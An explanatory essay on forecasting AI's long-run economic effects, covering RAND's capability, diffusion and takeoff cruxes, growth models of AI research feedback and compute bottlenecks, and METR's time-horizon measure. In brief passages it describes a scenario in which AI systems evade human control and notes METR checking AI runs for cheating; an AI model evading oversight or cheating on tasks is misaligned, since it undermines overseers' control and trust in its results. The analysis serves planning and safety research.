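# Planning for AI's long-run effects when the deciding facts are unknown

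## Why the forecasts split into branches

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy and society over the coming decades vary unusually widely. Some forecasters expect AI to be one more useful technology, with growth continuing at roughly its present pace. Others expect AI systems to take over most human work within a decade or two and growth to speed up several-fold, and some think a catastrophe is likely enough to plan for. A good part of this disagreement comes from a handful of factual questions that nobody can answer yet. Forecasters who assume different answers predict different futures, even though each may have reasoned well.

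In this kind of planning, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. Planners face risk when they know the possible outcomes and can defend the probabilities they give them, as an insurer can with house fires. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these gaps is enough. A crux is an open question whose answer would substantially change a given person's forecast, so different people can have different cruxes. The speed of AI progress is not a crux for an economist who thinks regulation will hold AI back for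 decades whatever the machines can do, but it may be the only crux for an engineer.

### Two planners and one pair of futures

Take an invented example. Two planners must decide today how much electricity capacity a country will need in 25 years, and both assume that demand grows in step with the economy. They also agree that only two futures are possible. If AI proves to be an ordinary technology, the economy grows by 2% a year and multiplies by 1.02^25, or about 1.64. If AI does far more than that, growth runs at 8% a year and the economy multiplies by 1.08^25, about 6.85. The planners differ on one thing only. The sceptical planner gives the fast future a 10% chance and the bullish planner gives it 60%. Their averages are:

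- sceptical planner: 0.9 × 1.64 + 0.1 × 6.85 ≈ 2.2
- bullish planner: 0.4 × 1.64 + 0.6 × 6.85 ≈ 4.8

If each planner builds for the average, the sceptical planner ends up with about a third more capacity than the country needs in the slow future, and less than a third of what it needs in the fast one. The bullish planner builds nearly three times what the country needs in the slow future and still falls 30% short in the fast one. The averages, 2.2 and 4.8, correspond to steady growth of about 3.1% and 6.4% a year, and neither planner expects either rate.

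In an ordinary error band, the middle is the most likely outcome, and a plan made for it is never far wrong. For example, a forecaster who is confident of growth near 2%, give or take half a point, expects an economy between 1.45 and 1.85 times its present size. Stretching that band to reach 6.85 would misrepresent what the planners think, because it would put the most weight on the middle, where both of them put none. It would also hide the most useful fact about their dispute, which is that their conditional forecasts (estimates that assume some other event occurs) are identical. Both expect 1.64 if AI is ordinary and 6.85 if it is not, so they will agree on the number once they know which is true.

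An investor loses nothing by planning from the average forecast if their gains rise in direct proportion to the size of the economy and they can survive either outcome. The average works less well for deciding how many power stations to build, because a surplus in one future doesn't make up for a shortage in the other.

Not every open question produces branches. Business strategy writers in McKinsey Quarterly distinguish a future that will be one of a few discrete scenarios from one that could fall anywhere within a range. They say the range depends on a limited number of variables and contains no natural scenarios. Growth under AI could come in at 4%, so two branches are a simplification. The simplification is fair when different answers would set off different mechanisms, but poor when they would only change the strength of the same mechanism.

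Central bankers have had a similar argument. The Bank of England used to publish a most likely path for inflation and growth with a fan of probabilities around it. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and told it to drop the fan charts and regularly publish alternative scenarios, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. He said the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and that the public paid them little attention. He was addressing a slightly different problem from the planners', but he arrived at the same remedy.

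### The three questions in RAND's report

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent attempt to name the open questions. The RAND team behind it asks why experts disagree about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The team finds three cruxes, which it calls capability, diffusion and takeoff. It discloses that language models wrote most of the first draft, which human researchers directed, checked and revised. The paper synthesizes existing work and contains no new data. Its picture of what AI systems can do dates from early 2026, so parts of it are already out of date, though the questions have held up better.

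Capability is the question of whether present methods suffice. Developers build today's systems by training large neural networks on ever more data with ever more computing power. Optimists point to scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably as computing power and data grow. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and optimists see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. If human-written text runs short, which one estimate puts between 2026 and 2032, they expect machine-generated text and better training to make up the shortfall. Some doubters want only targeted changes to the architecture. Others think that current systems lack any real model of the world or grasp of cause and effect, and that fluent language doesn't prove understanding. The most pessimistic think today's systems cannot even invent the architectures that would succeed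 them, so progress must wait for human breakthroughs.

Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, at least ten times the price of frontier runs when they wrote. The key evidence would be whether any improvement carries over to problems unlike anything in the training data, to causal reasoning, and to long tasks of many steps. Higher benchmark scores will not settle the matter, because both camps expect them. The team concedes that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell real generalisation from very good interpolation. The training runs may therefore be funded before anyone can reliably interpret their results.

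People who agree about what AGI could do may still disagree about how fast it would change the economy. They differ over diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms and the economy. Those who expect fast diffusion note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and they argue that a highly capable system could remove the obstacles to its own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that sign-ups are the wrong measure, because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to give approval, someone has to accept liability, and physical work needs robots and factories. After American manufacturers began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector.

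Statistics on present-day AI do little to show which of these camps is right. Slow diffusion would produce small effects on the whole economy, but so would the early years of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years on reorganisation and training before the gains appear. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that evidence will gradually settle the diffusion question. The question may stay open until much stronger systems meet the real barriers, or until somebody works out in theory how capable a system must be to get past them.

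Takeoff concerns how fast AI systems improve once they match people on key cognitive tasks. The report describes three camps. Gradualists reason that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. They expect each step to have visible effects, and they expect getting from human-level to far superhuman systems to take years. A second camp expects research feedback, the loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory before outsiders notice anything. A third camp expects bottlenecks to persist. In their view, shortages of hardware, data or ideas could keep superhuman systems a decade or more away even after AI systems had fully automated research.

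The direct evidence would be the share of frontier AI research that AI systems carry out. Sarma and colleagues give two reasons to treat it with caution. First, rising automation might only keep progress at its current pace, as each advance gets harder to find. Second, the laboratories own the best data (internal productivity figures, logs of code changes), while much of the public evidence is self-reported by researchers with an incentive to talk up AI's contribution. The team would like the laboratories to share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium.

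The answers combine. Fast takeoff with slow diffusion would mean large advances in the laboratories and an economy that looked much as before. With gradual takeoff and rapid diffusion, the economy could change a great deal without any dramatic jump in the technology. RAND's table of positions sorts the usual combinations into four types:

| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Implied date |
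|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Present methods suffice, with incremental improvements | Probably rapid | AI-driven research shortens it | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues, but AGI needs targeted new architectures | Pace uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning meets fundamental limits | No view given | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
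| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow, because of barriers to deployment | May run ahead inside laboratories | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

These are ideal types, and real people mix them. The last row dates a different event from the others, so someone can be a scaling maximalist about the technology and an economic sceptic about its effects without contradiction. The RAND team attaches very different policies to the rows: urgent spending on safety for the maximalist, steady building of capacity for the nearer-end advocate, governance of narrow AI for the sceptical end, and a labour policy that reacts to events for the economic sceptic. A government that adopts one row's forecast without saying so is already close to adopting its policy.

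### Alignment and access

RAND's team selected questions that affect the date of AGI. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, may affect the date very little but the outcome enormously. The same is true of who gets to use the strongest systems. Both are among the six critical uncertainties in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes two opposite, plausible extremes for each in 2030.

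The Office includes alignment on its "security" scale. At the bad extreme, AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, and nobody can fully explain their reasoning. At the good extreme, they act as intended, stay under control, and reason in ways people can follow. The Office also puts malicious use on this scale, which is awkward because a perfectly obedient system used by a criminal would score well on alignment and badly on misuse.

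*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, shows how far apart experts are on controlling AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. He expects advanced AI to emerge gradually and countermeasures to develop alongside it, much as spam filters followed spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require hugely complex software to run without bugs for a century or more while the system rewrote itself, and that a failure that ends humanity allows no second attempt. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether a large number of well-behaved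 AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irrecoverable failures. The first of these disagreements is also RAND's takeoff question, so a planner should not treat alignment and takeoff as independent.

Access to frontier AI could also range between two extremes. At one, a few companies and countries monopolise it, prices are high, releases are restricted, and closed systems are far ahead of open-weight ones (whose trained parameters anyone can download). At the other, many companies and countries compete, open systems are about as good as closed ones, and frontier models are cheap enough for everybody. Neither extreme is clearly better. In the Government Office for Science's scenario with the widest access, economic opportunity and malicious use both spread broadly.

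### Facts, definitions, values and choices

Some disagreement about the future of AI comes from definitions rather than from different beliefs about facts or causes, present or future. RAND's team distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. In one survey, AI researchers' median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Koçak and colleagues found something similar in discussions of AI companions, where the conclusions of an optimist and a pessimist were compatible in about three-quarters of pairings.

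Differing values are another source of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. Often people disagree about both causes and values. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. According to Koçak and colleagues, they differ on two causal questions, whether the gains will concentrate and whether displacement will correct itself, and on two questions of value, whether the transition is desirable on balance and whether it calls for urgent policy even if most people gain. Evidence could narrow their causal disagreements, but their disagreements about values need negotiation.

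The disputes over AI's existential risk and its effect on jobs appear to be mostly factual. Koçak and colleagues sorted the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On existential risk, 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. On jobs, 48% concerned forecasts, 38% causes, and about 7% each current facts and values. Values made up a larger share in the debate on AI and human relationships, but the sample was too small to be sure.

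These percentages are rough. They describe the guests of one podcast that leans towards science and technology, and language models did the sorting. Speakers left over 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and could easily have missed conflicts of values that nobody voiced. But the researchers cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months, and it also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts. It is therefore plausible that most of the disagreement over existential risk and jobs concerns open questions.

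Governments have not yet decided whether to restrict the strongest models, but it is easy to mistake an open choice like this for a fact that someone could discover. Forecasts can also affect such choices, since optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed up the development they predict. A planner can treat other people's choices much like other unknowns, but the planner's own choices do not belong in the forecast. The Government Office for Science therefore leaves UK policy interventions out of its scenarios, so that departments can test policies against them. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for the same reason, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomacy.

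### Answers that come in time

More data can resolve some of the uncertainty about AI. Larger training runs will give at least a partial answer on capability, and anyone can follow prices and the gap between open and closed models from year to year. The Government Office for Science writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data, which is too strong as a general rule. The practical difficulty is getting answers in time, and that depends on when the decision must be made as much as on the question.

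A government that wants a retraining system in place by 2034 and needs six years to build it would have to decide in 2028. If good evidence on diffusion arrived in 2031, it would be three years too late for this government, but early enough for a firm that can retrain its staff in two years. These figures are hypothetical, but Sarma and colleagues observe that retraining capacity, portable benefits and the fiscal room for better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for displacement before it starts will leave workers unprotected.

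Takeoff is even harder to foresee. Outsiders might see research feedback building up if the laboratories shared their internal data. Otherwise, there may be no clear evidence of a rapid takeoff until it is under way. Alignment is also hard to judge, and the Government Office for Science expects the safety of AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they grow more capable. Some leaders of frontier laboratories think AGI is only one to four years away. Sarma and colleagues warn that, on that timetable, the most consequential decisions may have to be made before any of RAND's three questions has an answer.

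## Growth models and the parameters that divide them

Sarma and colleagues raise the takeoff question of whether research feedback will make AI progress speed up or fade. Economists have a standard way to model this. In most of their models, research effort produces better software, which increases the effort available for the next round. The results range from a brief spurt to infinite growth in finite time, usually depending on one or two exponents that nobody has measured well.

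### When better software speeds up research

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same performance. Software here means what Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* counts under that name: training techniques, architectures and the way programmers implement algorithms. Let R stand for research effort. The usual model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones's work on innovation in the 1990s, is:

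growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace of research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. Below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles it, because researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

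While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI systems do all of it instead, better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, so R rises in step with A, and the right-hand side becomes c × A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. When r is below 1, AI systems still improve AI systems, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

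For example, if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one.

| Months needed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| First two doublings | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Tenth doubling alone | 78 | 12 | 3.4 |
| All ten doublings | 363 | 120 | 70 |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. At r = 1.2 that takes less than six years, and at r = 0.7 it takes thirty years. Yet after two doublings the two paths are only about four months apart, so an observer with two years of noisy data would struggle to tell which path the world was on.

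At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would in theory fit into 93 months, though physical limits would intervene first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

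The constant c does not affect whether growth accelerates. If the first doubling took six months instead of 12, ten doublings at r = 0.7 would take about 182 months, and each would still be slower than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without pushing this number above 1, and the number need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability. Fast progress and impressive models are therefore poor evidence that r exceeds 1.

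### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures of effort, one of which was the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language modelling. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large and included values below 1.

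The other measure combined OpenAI's compute spending and headcount since late 2022. Each year, spending grew about 3.7-fold and headcount about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, r is about 0.96. Two reasonable measures of effort therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

Both have flaws that Ho and Whitfill describe in detail. A count of language papers misses some relevant effort in other fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision. Figures for a single company leave out the academic work it draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort in company laboratories, so including it would raise r. For output, the only figure available is an average rate of software progress, which the estimates assume has been constant.

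The model itself may also fail in an intelligence explosion, where forecasters most need it. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The model also treats better AI as more AI workers, but infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve little, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much cleverer researcher is worth.

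Forecasters who need a number have to use a wide range to reflect this uncertainty. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden vary r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. One reader objected that people would mistake the formality of such estimates for evidence. The objection is fair, since whether the model predicts an explosion depends mostly on the range chosen for r. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to stress-test influential takeoff models the way others test climate and macroeconomic models.

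### Computing power as a bottleneck

So far, R has depended on AI labour alone. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and better software does not create more chips. Whether this stops the feedback depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity function. If computing power K and research labour L have equal weights, research input F is:

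F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input to production can replace another. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If K then stays at its present level while AI labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero, and F can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting value.

| Elasticity σ | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
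|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | None |
| 2 | 266-fold | None |

Small errors in σ matter more as it approaches 1. At 0.9, the ceiling is already 512-fold.

Even if compute limits the speed-up, software could still improve dramatically within a year. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrived overnight, with σ at 0.8 and both λ and β at 1. Software progress would start at 16 times its old rate, then slow as ideas got harder to find, returning to the old rate once the software was 16 times better. If the first doubling would have taken 12 months at the old level of effort, all four doublings would take about 11 months with the extra labour and 15 years without it.

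Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a similar case, with ρ at −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83). In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Davidson quotes Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other.

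Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They first worked out what an explosion would require, with the stock of chips fixed and AI systems able to replace human researchers completely:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research input must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves.

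The last condition is implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion with no help from AI. The middle condition is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, which divides all their estimates of r by three and brings each below 1. Their estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to about 0.32. An elasticity of exactly 1 therefore removes the ceiling on research input but may still leave the feedback too weak to sustain itself.

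To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. A laboratory that buys much more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages can evidently substitute one for the other. The estimated elasticity, from 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible. They then assumed instead that laboratories must test ideas near the scale at which they will use them, and measured the research input in experiments close to the size of the leading models. With that one change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

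The same purchases support either side of the disagreement, depending on whether computing is priced per calculation or per near-frontier experiment. A single calculation became far cheaper relative to a researcher's wage over the decade, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for other things. However, the leading models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. On that measure, laboratories were spending a larger share on an input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

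Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The one based on raw computing power has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and it changed completely. The estimate also drops to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. That puts it on the other side of the threshold in their own theory, although they describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. Still, the ceiling implied by 0.89, around 300-fold with equal weights, is too high to be much of a constraint.

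Compute per researcher has risen by orders of magnitude without either labour or compute becoming a hard limit, which is evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw computing power. It is weaker evidence about the elasticity between labour and near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed far less.

The weakest data concern research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that it equalled a third of training compute in every firm and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio doesn't affect the estimates as long as the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on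 experiments could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments a firm could run never changed.

Giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power would provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive, so they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

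A low elasticity does not necessarily settle the question either, because AI systems can become more capable as well as more numerous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The remaining human tasks would limit what more copies of the same system could add, but a more capable system could take over some of those tasks and so raise the limit. The analysis deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it does not answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

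### From the laboratory to the whole economy

Models of the whole economy divide over much the same assumption. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 19.9% of tasks in the US economy, by value, are exposed to AI, and he expects firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. Early trials suggested savings of about 27% on labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs once he allows for capital. The product is:

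0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would therefore be about 0.66% higher after a decade. Acemoglu lowers this estimate to 0.53% because the trials covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn.

In the same calculation, the gain would be 2.9% if firms used AI for every exposed task. If they used it for every task in the economy with the same saving, productivity would rise by 14.4%, or about 1.4% a year for ten years. Even this extreme case is far below the 8% annual growth in the example of the two planners, because the cost of each task falls only once and the savings don't lead to further gains. Acemoglu leaves out faster scientific discovery, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. The calculation is a reasonable estimate of what early AI assistants might do, but it cannot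 test whether research feedback will occur.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show why growth might stay moderate even if AI automated far more work. Automation makes some tasks cheaper, and when tasks complement one another, people then spend a smaller share of their income on the automated ones. A larger share goes to tasks that are hard to automate, and slow improvement in those tasks limits the growth of the whole economy.

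The constant-elasticity function shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and AI does some tasks in unlimited quantities for free while the inputs to all the others stay fixed. If the automated tasks made up 4.6% of the economy, total output would rise by at most 5%. Automating half the economy would double output, and automating 99% would multiply it by 100. These limits would be higher if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks (automating half would then quadruple output), but output would still be limited unless AI could do every task.

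Aghion, Jones and Jones also derive conditions under which automation would lead to explosive growth, so their paper supports both camps. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome depends on whether recursive self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. The article adds that newer models can draw on evidence the three economists did not have, such as scaling laws and the growth in the stock of AI computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022.

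Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, uses this evidence. Tasks still complement one another in GATE, but the share that AI can do rises with effective compute (computing power multiplied by software quality) and eventually reaches 100%. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and software based on the returns they expect. Because computing power can do the work of labour, and investors can add chips much faster than a country can add workers, growth in the model rises far above historical rates, starting before automation is complete.

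GATE resembles the earlier takeoff model in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), which also links the share of automated tasks to effective compute. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years. In both models, partial automation speeds up the research and investment that lead to full automation.

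These forecasts differ in the share of tasks that stay with people. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI leaves more than 95% of tasks untouched for ten years. The bottleneck that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe lasts as long as some essential tasks cannot be automated. In GATE and Davidson's model, no tasks are left to people once effective compute passes a certain level. No one has observed that level, so modellers have to assume it. If GATE kept its other equations but assumed that 10% of essential work would always need people, it would produce a large, one-off rise in output instead of the sustained rapid growth that Epoch AI gets.

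Economic growth could also strengthen the research feedback. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of three loops. In the first, better AI speeds up software research. In the second, the income from better AI pays for more training compute and data, and in the third, it pays for more research compute. Suppose, for illustration, that these loops had strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. None could sustain an acceleration alone, but their sum of 1.1 would be enough. A forecaster who looks only at software might rule out an acceleration too soon. The income loops don't need a transformed economy, since an AI company's own revenue can pay for its next chips, but they are slower, and including them means estimating five more elasticities.

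An acceleration in the laboratory might also fail to reach the economy, because the abilities that improve algorithms may be narrower than those that most paid work requires. Software and mathematics have answers that a machine can check easily, and Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be concentrated in fields like these. In Sarma and colleagues' terms, takeoff would then be fast while diffusion stayed slow.

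### How strong the feedback is now

Most of these models describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues have also tried to measure how strong the feedback is now, by multiplying three quantities. A product above 1 would mean that the acceleration sustains itself.

1. **The return to research.** This is r again, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
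2. **The effect of software on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Their value of 6.5 means that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one extra point on the index adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate what it would have to be.

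With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point would have to make AI research roughly 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research roughly 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, or about 9% a point, compounded. The required gain is 15% a point, which would have made the staff more than nine times as productive. The feedback is therefore only about 60% as strong as it would need to be.

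Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes people's tasks, and labour is only one input to research. Both considerations suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones.

The rate of software progress is a more serious weakness, because the published estimates differ enough to reverse the verdict. The threshold changes as follows if research effort still triples every year and nothing else changes:

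| Software progress per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining only, at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% | No |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% | No |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |

Cunningham and colleagues list all four rates. The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, and the threefold one from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Since 2024, developers have disclosed little about the computing power behind their models, so outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is more accurate.

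The growth of research effort is also uncertain, but the likely error is in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than estimated and the threshold is higher. The formula also assumes steady growth, which would end if the feedback took hold.

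A second way to estimate the missing quantity, which doesn't rely on engineers' own sense of their productivity, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by the value of better systems relative to more of them. Older data put that relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, laboratories would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI systems to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall just short. By this method, an acceleration looks further away than it does in the staff survey. But the 0.15 to 0.3 range combines two studies of different tasks and model generations, and no laboratory has published its spending share.

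The value of 6.5 rests on the assumption that better software and more training compute are interchangeable. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until someone built a bigger cluster, and research feedback on a fixed stock of chips would stall. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became scarce, laboratories or their AI systems might look for algorithms that suit small runs.

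There is also some direct evidence that automated research runs into diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an apple-harvesting robot that takes only the low-hanging fruit. The research organisation METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and each further 1% cost roughly $2,500 in human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a late record, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars. One heavily optimised task cannot represent all AI research, but the returns to extra AI labour on this task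 fell quickly.

These estimates are not independent. Parker Whitfill is an author of the study of the four laboratories, the two estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, and the 2026 calibration, and all three use the same few datasets on computing power and staff. In a note published by METR (2026) on the 2026 paper, he and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They also find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

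## Tests of what AI systems can do and whether they stay within instructions

Calibrating a growth model or answering Sarma and colleagues' capability question requires a measure of how capable AI systems are. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a system has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe the task's difficulty, and when the system succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

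### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write such a curve is:

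p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. The 80% horizon, where the same curve passes through 0.8, is H × 4^(−1/k).

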